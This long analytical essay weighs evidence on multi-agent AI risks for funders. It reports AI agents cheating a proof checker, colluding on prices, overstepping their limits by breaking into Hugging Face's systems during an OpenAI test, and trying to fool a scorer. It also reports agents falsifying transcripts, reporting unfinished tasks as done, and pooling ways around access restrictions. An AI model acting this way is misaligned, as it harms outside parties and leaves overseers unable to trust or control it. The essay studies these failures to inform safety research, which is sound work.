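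In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw that made the checker accept false proofs. The trick appeared in the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Most of the agents did not use the trick. The researchers classed 9% as exploiters and 5% as converts, which hesitated before joining in. Another 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed the trick. Nearly two-thirds of the agents that knew about it refused to use it. Those agents could complain, but they could not remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and nobody was reading their complaints as they came in.

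A lone agent could have found the flaw, so a developer who tested many agents separately might have discovered it too. The group added speed and pressure. Some agents began cheating after they saw false proofs being accepted and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because cheats kept claiming the problems first. Clark's account describes one run, with no matching run in which the agents worked alone, so it doesn't show how many would have cheated anyway.

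The protests are encouraging and suggest practical changes. If agents had been able to challenge a proof before it entered the library, or if a person had been watching the complaints, the cheating might have stopped with the agent that started it. The researchers call for tools of this kind, but the run Clark describes did not test them.

### Six agents under attack

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents in a setting messier than the usual laboratory task and closer to real work. The agents had their own email accounts, files and computers, and were connected to group chats. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them fail.

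The paper presents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent, trying to keep a secret, disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. These problems are serious, but most could arise with only one agent and one person. A few involved interaction between agents, as when unsafe practices spread from one agent to another or an agent passed on defamatory claims to the rest.

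Other attacks failed. Agents refused to help forge emails, and in one case they coordinated over suspicious requests, so contact between agents can also protect them. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single example can show, and did not set out to compare groups with lone agents. The agents were also less independent than expected, since people initiated most of their actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study is better evidence that agents are insecure than that groups of agents are a separate problem.

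### When a group does as well or better

Groups also have advantages, and Anthropic measured one. It asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. It gave them a shared forum and told them to check each other's findings. For comparison, it ran separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), or about ten flaws per million tokens. The separate agents found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. When Anthropic counted only the parts that both had searched, it judged the two methods about equally efficient.

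They were still useful together because their findings overlapped on only 12 flaws. Agents in the group built their own tools and began to specialise. No member's mistake ruined another's work, which is why flaw-hunting suits groups.

Agents had more difficulty building something together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the finished version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got its changes accepted. The games were bad in every case, so smoother teamwork did not produce a better game.

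### What has changed with newer models

Some of the older results may be weak evidence about current systems. Hammond and colleagues ran both the news experiment and the ambulance experiment on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Given enough time, a current model might notice that the other car is following a different convention.

The newer experiments suggest that progress in models reduces some failures but not others. Groups of better models share information more fully and settle disputes over conflicting instructions more often. High prices, however, appeared with GPT-4 in 2023 and with GPT-5.2 and Claude models in 2026. A more capable model should be better at choosing the right candidate in a committee, because that is its task. But a pricing agent that keeps prices high is already succeeding at its task, so greater skill is no reason to expect lower prices.

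These results largely match what Hammond and colleagues predicted about collusion, but they fit less well with their worry that more capable agents may make conflict worse. The agents in the programming fight had different goals, yet the most capable model handled it best. However, all three stood to lose from an endless fight, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one agent could win outright and keep what it won. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not always more cooperative, since its Mythos models were also quick to lock others out. Because Anthropic sells the models it tested, outside replication would be valuable.

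### How far the results carry over

The payoffs in these experiments are invented. In the pricing games, no new competitor enters when prices rise and no customer complains to a regulator. In simulations of war by Rivera and others (2024), all five language models tested escalated at times, even when peaceful options were available. But no real soldiers were at risk, and the models may have been imitating stories about war in their training data. Real stakes might make agents, or at least the people who run them, more careful.

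The effect of instructions is hard to predict. A single sentence in the instructions changed prices in the market experiments, while organising the game-building teams in three different ways made little difference. A firm's instructions will be longer than a researcher's and will probably include legal advice, so laboratory prices don't show what that firm's agent would charge.

The most important limitation may be that the experiments use copies of one model to represent different principals. Copies tend to make the same choices, so if real agents are more varied, the experiments exaggerate the danger of everyone failing at once. Using copies may also make cooperation look too easy. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and an older algorithm failed to sustain high prices together, though a large and a small version of the same model did. *Agents of Chaos* used models from two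 developers, but the Kimi agents and the Claude agents were in separate group chats. If most firms end up buying agents from one or two developers, the experiments with copies will be more realistic than they look now.

### A mechanism and its frequency

A good experiment can establish that a mechanism exists. Rewinding the market and inserting a worry about price wars showed that the worry raises prices. Giving one agent all the facts showed that the committee caused the failure, not the model's reasoning. Anyone who doubts that agents can collude without instructions, or that a group can do worse than its members, now has to explain these results. The experiments make the second premise of the neglectedness argument considerably less speculative than when Clifton wrote his agenda.

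Experiments measure only how often agents fail, in situations that researchers chose because failure seemed likely. They cannot establish how often a mechanism will cause serious harm, which also depends on how often the situation arises, whether anyone intervenes, and how much damage follows. With Mythos 5, about 2% of the programming fights did not end in a truce. If that rate carries over to real projects, and one project in 1,000 gives agents conflicting instructions, then one project in 50,000 has a fight without a truce. If one project in ten gives conflicting instructions, the figure is one in 500. Repeating the experiment would make the 2% more precise but would not narrow this hundredfold gap, because only records from real deployments can show how often agents receive conflicting instructions.

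## What deployed agents and real incidents show

Companies can watch how their own agents behave in real use, but they publish little of what they see. Still, what they published in 2026 shows that at least one kind of multi-agent system is no longer rare. This changes one part of the neglectedness argument, because in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues attributed the shortage of research partly to the rarity of multi-agent systems.

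### How common multi-agent systems have become

In 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. In September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and claimed a solution. The two numbers measure different things, because OpenAI's agents shared one goal, whereas many of Anthropic's may never have affected each other.

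The shift to agents working together was quick and partly deliberate. In June 2025 Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, compared the AIs of the time to cavemen because each one worked in isolation. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, he has since said that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to pursue goals together. Developers also have a commercial reason to continue, because splitting a task among many agents lets them use more computing power to get better results.

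Both of these systems have a single principal. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation still described systems with many principals as only beginning to emerge, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents with different principals deal with each other. Teams of agents inside one company are therefore no longer rare, as they were when Hammond and colleagues wrote, but markets of rival firms' agents may still be, and the case for separate research is strongest for those markets.

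### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network opened in January 2026, looked like an exception. AI agents belonging to many different people could post and comment there while their owners watched. The site soon claimed 1.5 million agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz got into its poorly protected database and found that about 17,000 people owned them all, an average of 88 each. The site also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, so a person could pose as one.

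Some posts alarmed people because agents appeared to be founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this came from people. The software behind many of the agents activated them at regular intervals, so agents acting on their own posted regularly, while those steered by a person posted irregularly. Li could not trace any of the episodes that spread widely to a clearly autonomous agent.

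Moltbook's agents also interacted less than one would expect from the number registered. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents wrote some 14,000 posts and 115,000 comments. Fully 93.5% of the comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few templates. Most of these agents had little effect on each other, so the number of registered agents is a poor measure of multi-principal activity. A count of purchases or contracts between different people's agents would be much more useful.

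### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of a group of agents happened under a single principal. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

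Some of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw offered no way in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. An agent with one of these tasks noticed that it could leave notes for others in a shared store of software packages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

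Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any of the tasks. But the agents had also read the academic paper describing the test. They inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they set out to fool it.

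This led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for records of other runs of the test that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July one agent found a way into the company's systems, and others reproduced it. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. They reached servers that Hugging Face used for its live service and downloaded four private collections of code.

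A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th. The scorer that the agents had spent days trying to fool did not check how they got their answers, so they could have received full marks on the first night by submitting what they already knew.

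### Whether this was a multi-agent failure

The attack counts as a multi-agent failure because it probably would not have happened, or would have done much less harm, if each agent had acted alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

But the harm would also not have happened if every agent had done what OpenAI wanted. The instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and then joined in. Like collusion between a monitoring agent and the agent it is monitoring, the incident therefore gives little support to the claim that alignment is not enough. A case like the restaurant bookings would be better evidence for that claim, but nobody has documented one yet.

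### The case that communication made the harm possible

Sharing discoveries can turn an unlikely attack into a likely one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack requires three separate discoveries and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of making all three. If 1,000 agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only about 0.1%. If they share everything they find, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the group's chance of making all three is over 99.9%.

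The real steps varied in difficulty and depended on each other. One agent found both working login details for Hugging Face and the first way in, so it might have got that far alone. But it apparently began searching for login details because another agent had asked on the message board. A different agent then used what the first had posted to gain much deeper access.

The group could also run experiments that a single agent could not. OpenAI shuts an agent down once it submits its answer, so the agent never sees how the scoring works. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information about the scoring to the others after being shut down. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time and pressed them to take such risks for the others' benefit. One agent acted as a manager and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators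 picked at random had at some point received work that originated with this manager.

Contact with the group also drew in agents that had not planned an attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% joined quickly. Many reasoned that the attack was unethical but that helping their peers was worthwhile, while a few refused. OpenAI lists messages between its models as one of three causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

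David Krueger, Critch's co-author, now runs an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he compares such a group of agents to a colony of bees, which might be better understood as having a single mind. The comparison makes the group sound more unified than it was. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns against attributing loyalty or fear of death to the agents, but still finds it troubling that agents gave up their own runs to help the rest without any operator telling them to.

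Wijk and colleagues note that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and communication was one of several useful means.

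### The case that one bad model was copied and badly contained

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% or so were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale but ran here without its cybersecurity safeguards. If one model tends to cheat and a company runs it thousands of times, it is not surprising that many of the copies cheat.

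OpenAI's review of the experimental model's training supports this reading. In one exercise, an agent working alone had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website provided no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself control of the computer and changed the time that way. The reward it received made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

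The message board surprised OpenAI, but the agents' habit of communicating came partly from their training. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool, and it believes they kept trying to communicate when the tool was missing. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels, and the training then reinforced that too.

OpenAI also missed chances to stop them. Agents in training were leaving each other notes by 12 May, when one wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" An internal team noticed such messages around 26 May. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed the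 tests on 7 July, while the leaders in charge of incident response still did not grasp why the message board mattered.

The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the most sceptical view in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. He describes an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and then carries it out. He thinks anyone who runs such a loop unsupervised for days should expect it to drift from its purpose, and that the company is at fault for running it. He wants regulators to place strong constraints on such systems and enforce them with tough liability standards for any damage.

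Newport at first explained the "swarm" as the usual setup in which one agent delegates parts of its task to helpers. Readers objected that these agents had separate tasks and were never supposed to meet. On 1 September he added a correction accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents, and said the most unexpected part of the incident was that they left messages for each other. The correction contradicts his explanation of why the group was nothing new but doesn't affect his argument about responsibility.

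He also doubts that the agents' written reasoning reveals their motives, because language models sometimes invent plausible reasons after the fact. That is a fair warning about any single quotation, but the agents' conduct fits the motive that Wijk and colleagues attribute to them. They already had the answers and still spent days trying to hide how they had got them, which makes little sense unless they expected someone to check.

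### What would decide between the two readings

The readings are compatible, since badly behaved copies can still do more damage together than apart. But they differ on what would have happened without the message board. OpenAI could test this by running the same model on the same tasks with every shared channel cut off, and counting how many agents attack an outside target.

The tens of thousands of agents in the original test do not provide a clean comparison between those that found the board and those that did not. Agents that found it tended to have impossible tasks and more time to work on them. Only 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that never found the board may have behaved better simply because they had easier work.

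OpenAI's remedies also suggest that the incident calls for little separate research on multi-agent risks. Its plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and better incident response, and a company worried about a single agent would do much the same. In early experiments with the instructions and software that customers use, the models became over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. If that result holds up, most of the danger in this case had a simple remedy that requires no theory of how groups of agents behave.

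Over 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack, so developers could usefully test whether a single agent joins in when shown a scripted message board on which others are planning something forbidden. Standard tests that give an agent a task to do alone would miss this weakness.

### Older cases with many principals

The Flash Crash of 2010 is in some ways better evidence for the neglectedness argument, although it did not involve language models. On the afternoon of 6 May, American share prices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

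That September, the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published an explanation. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of share prices), worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed according to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra trading made the market look busy, so the program sold faster.

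Each program was following its owner's instructions and would have been fairly harmless by itself. The owners were rivals, so none of them could have fixed the system alone. The futures market stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

Language-model agents could fall into the same kind of loop if each reacts to activity that the others create. They are much slower than trading programs, which leaves people more time to intervene, and they can consider context that a simple selling rule ignores. But the futures market had an operator who recorded every trade and could halt all trading at once, while agents dealing with each other across the open internet have no such operator. The example therefore supports research on how to monitor and pause groups of agents more than any forecast of how often such groups will crash.

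The harm at the German petrol stations developed more slowly. Assad and colleagues could not see which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing habits, such as much more frequent price adjustments. Stations might have adopted the software because they expected better margins anyway. To allow for this, the economists used the adoption decisions of each brand's head office, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

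In markets with two stations, margins rose 28% when both adopted the software but did not change when only one did. This is the strongest reason to attribute the rise to the interaction between the programs, because software that merely helped a station set prices well should have raised its margin whatever its rival used. The increase also took about a year to appear, which fits programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

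The same incentive applies to agents built on language models, and Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without a year of learning. But German stations must report every price change to a public database, so rivals can easily follow each other. Keppo and colleagues found that agents with less access to a rival's past prices charged much less. Agents that negotiate each sale in private may therefore find it harder to collude than petrol stations did, unless they also find a private way to communicate.

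### What incidents cannot show

Nobody knows how many interactions between agents pass without trouble, so incidents do not give a failure rate. The 700 attackers in the ExploitGym test were 58% of the agents that used the message board. If 30,000 agents took the test, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attackers would be about 2% of those tested. They would be a tiny fraction of 1% of all the agents working that week, including those booking meetings or correcting code. A funder who wants to know the risk from ordinary use needs this last figure, and no one has the data to calculate it.

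Companies also choose which failures to report. Clark describes an incident in mid-June 2026 in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's wrote 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents were meant to have read-only internet access, but they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. Outside researchers revealed the incident. OpenAI has since acknowledged it and says it is working out when and how to disclose such incidents. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so there have probably been more such incidents than the public record shows.

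The record of incidents is also biased towards sudden failures. A company is likely to notice an attack, whereas motorists who pay slightly too much for petrol may never find out. Economists needed detailed price data to discover that harm. Counting incidents would therefore make security failures look like most of the problem even if collusion cost people more.

Even a thorough investigation can leave the cause of an incident in dispute. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, while OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for the outside investigation, and it could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, these removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit worrying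 that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by what they wrote.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and suspected that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was, which matters for choosing between the two readings. The attackers had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

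METR has called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigating the Flash Crash took longer. In 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the fall.

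## What expert surveys and forecasts say

Neither experiments nor incidents show how often groups of agents will cause serious harm, so funders often rely on expert judgement. In surveys, specialists have ranked multi-agent work near the top of the research areas they think deserve more money, but they have not ranked multi-agent risks near the top for expected harm.

### Which research areas experts would fund

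O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked AI researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 took part. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5.

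The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get what they call "promise", which can be at most 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, which left 76. These are the results for the areas that concern interacting agents:

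| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
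| Detecting and preventing collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |
| Peer incentivisation and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 11.25 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 9.80 |

Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Debate, an alignment technique in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge, scored 14.35, lower than each of the first six areas in the table. These ratings suggest the opposite of Shah's 2021 guess that an extra technical researcher would do somewhat more good on alignment.

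O'Brien and colleagues stress that every area in their multi-agent category reached the top 30, but this is true only because they put the last two areas in the table in a different category. The raters gave the lowest importance scores in the table to mechanism design, which means devising rules under which self-interested parties do best by behaving well. Yet this is the area closest to the problem of rival firms' agents, where the case for separate research is strongest. The raters may have doubted that better rules would prevent anything as bad as 100 deaths. They may also have known, as Critch did when he scored multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10, that some of the existing work has little to do with safety.

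There were so few raters that one person's score could change the ranking. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent metrics had scored the area's importance as 3 instead of 5, it would have fallen from 7th place to 14th. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area.

The raters agreed about multi-agent security, which had one of the five narrowest spreads in the survey. The published average and variance imply that four of the seven raters scored its importance 5 and three scored it 4. But they chose to rate the category because they knew it, and researchers tend to think their own field matters. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. The bias cannot have affected everyone equally, since the people who chose to rate mechanism design were unimpressed by that topic.

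### Whether the survey measured neglectedness

IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the institute's own summary, lists multi-agent metrics and monitoring among areas that are "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". This may be correct, but the survey didn't test it, because O'Brien and colleagues did not ask how much money or how many researchers each area already had.

Neglectedness may still have influenced the tractability scores. The raters judged what a fixed sum would achieve rather than a proportional increase in funding, so a rater who knew her field was small could reasonably expect the money to achieve more. Her score would then combine tractability with neglectedness. A funder who multiplied the promise score by a separate neglectedness score would partly double-count neglectedness.

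The scale also hides how much the areas differ. The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest, whereas 80,000 Hours wants a hundredfold difference before it is reasonably confident in a ranking. A rater who strongly agrees that two areas would each reduce risk significantly has to give both a 5, even if she thinks one could prevent a thousand times as much harm as the other. The survey can therefore help a funder choose which areas to look into, but it is a poor basis for dividing a budget. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional.

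They recommend funding multi-agent testbeds within the first two years, for less than $10 million. This fits the scores, which are higher for measurement and monitoring than for theory throughout the list. It also fits the state of the evidence, because researchers can use a testbed to find out whether a risk is smaller or larger than people feared.

### How 272 experts judged the harms

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts about harms instead of research areas. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

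Multi-agent risks were one of 24 categories. The definition covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, much like Hammond and colleagues' definition. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that both take practical and cost-effective precautions.

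Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Those five averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. In a separate question, all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, and multi-agent risks were again not among the five chosen most often.

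Even with precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was above 5% for all 24 risks. It was above 10% for only five, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so the average estimate for multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%.

However, "catastrophic" covered very different outcomes. More than a million deaths qualified, and so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Pricing agents that raised prices very slightly across the economy could in principle pass the threshold without causing any deaths. One expert might have had price-fixing in mind and another a war, and their answers would have fallen in the same category.

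The percentages are also suspiciously high. The panel put the chance of catastrophe without new precautions at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% or higher. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask about this combined chance and that catastrophes are probably linked, which would lower it. They also mention forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. In at least one of those tournaments, an event had to cause 800 million deaths to count as a catastrophe, so the comparison is rough.

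Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The specialists in this survey rated only the risks in their own areas, where they might be more worried than most. This bias probably affects all 24 risks, so it distorts the percentages more than the ranking. The ranking is also imprecise, because the top five averages are only 0.05 apart.

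### How far the experts disagreed

Most central estimates were around "substantial" harm, which means up to 99 deaths or up to $100 million in losses, but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the average probability was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates could be much further apart.

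Experts disagreed more about risks with no record of past cases, such as misalignment, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues distinguish such disagreements from disagreements about who should act, for which they use multi-agent risks as an example. Experts might agree on all the facts and still differ over whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for what groups of agents do with it. More data would not settle that question, because the answer depends on how much responsibility people assign to distant causes.

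The categories also overlap. The attack on Hugging Face could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability, misalignment or a multi-agent failure. One expert warned that misalignment could cause billions in losses across many agents, and the study's summary of comments lists this warning under misalignment. The score for multi-agent risks may therefore cover only the harms that experts had not counted under other headings. A funder should not conclude from this score that interaction between agents adds little to the risks at the top of the list.

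Another result complicates the claim that the field is neglected. Of the 272 experts, 109 said they had expertise in multi-agent risks, making it the ninth most common specialism on the list. Experts could claim any number of specialisms, and knowing about a subject is different from working on it full time. Still, a large group of people might be able to move into multi-agent work quickly if someone funded it, which would make extra funding more effective.

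IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a press report on the study, quotes an expert who feared that if 100 or 200 agents on three continents were linked, nobody would know what was going on. This is a worry about monitoring, which O'Brien's raters thought a modest sum could improve. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work or what they would cost, so their study provides evidence about the importance of multi-agent risks but almost no evidence about their tractability.

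### Agendas that groups agree on

Other groups have published lists of priorities without such detailed scores. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a paper that the company wrote with RAND, a research organisation, and authors from several other bodies. The paper draws on input from more than 20 experts from AI companies, industry, government and universities. Irregular works with AI companies on security, so it has inside knowledge but also stands to gain from more spending on AI security.

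None of the paper's four themes is multi-agent risk itself, though governing AI agents that are under attack comes closest. The paper ranks priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which is closer to good done per dollar than O'Brien's promise score. According to Irregular, the most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment methods and incident response practices. Many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out and tend to need governments or large institutions.

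The IAPS survey found a similar pattern in security, where controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Security work that protects agents from each other may therefore be a job for governments and large companies, even if a philanthropist could usefully pay for tests that show where it is needed.

International agreement now covers the problems of agents in more depth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The document concentrates on what to research next and is a companion to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on threats from algorithmic bias to loss of control.

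Its priorities for multi-agent risks include red-teaming groups of agents (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses), monitoring groups of deployed agents so that somebody can detect and stop a coordinated campaign of misuse, and infrastructure that identifies agents and makes their actions traceable. A companion report on managing the risks of agents has "multi-agent stability" as one of its ten principles, and Casper and Mindermann say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. That supports the claim that the field is immature, but not necessarily that it is neglected.

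They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argue that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. For some multi-agent harms, then, the next dollar may do more good if spent on getting companies to adopt known safeguards than on research.

In a survey, someone who thinks that multi-agent risks are trivial lowers the average. In a joint document like this one, she may accept a sentence about them in exchange for a sentence about something she cares about, and readers will never learn that she had doubts. Adding a topic to a long list also takes very little away from the other topics, whereas an expert who may choose only three worries has to leave out 21. The presence of multi-agent research in the Singapore document therefore shows that many informed people find it respectable, but not how highly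 they rank it.

Joint documents have advantages too. Contributors can discuss what their terms mean before they agree on them. Companies and governments may be more willing to act on an agenda their own staff helped write than on the scores of seven anonymous raters.

### Why harm from interacting agents is hard to forecast

Questions on forecasting platforms are less vague than expert ratings because each must have an answer that somebody can check by a fixed date. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A "yes" would be important, but it would not show that interaction between agents contributed to the harm.

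Adding the words "because several agents interacted" would make the question much harder to resolve. Someone would have to decide whether the harm would have happened if each agent had acted alone. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had access to transcripts that the public will never see, and OpenAI still gave a different account of the agents' motives. A volunteer resolving forecasting questions from news reports would have little chance of settling such a dispute.

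Forecasting questions can also miss slow harms because they close before the evidence is available. A forecasting question on whether German petrol stations were colluding would probably have resolved to "no" if it had closed in 2018. Motorists were already paying more by then, but the economists' results came later.

Forecasters can instead ask about something easier to observe, such as whether a competition authority in America or the European Union will fine a company by 2029 because its language-model agents fixed prices. This wording would prevent most disputes about whether the answer is yes or no. But the answer would depend on how active the authorities are as well as on how often agents collude, so a lenient regulator would make the problem look smaller.

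### Reference classes and early signs

When a harm has few past cases, forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes they know, and their estimate can depend heavily on which set they choose. In an invented example, a forecaster wants to estimate the yearly chance of a serious crash in a market full of rival firms' agents. If she finds two serious crashes in 20 years of automated trading, her starting estimate is 10% a year. If she instead finds two in 200 years of combined experience across all kinds of online marketplaces, it is 1%. The choice is difficult because automated trading is closer to a market of agents in speed, but online marketplaces are closer in what people buy and sell.

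The agents' own record is too short to help much in estimating the chance of a disaster. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to estimate a chance from few observations, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of periods. After a single year without a disaster, it gives a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, for the next year, but nearly all of that figure comes from the numbers the rule adds.

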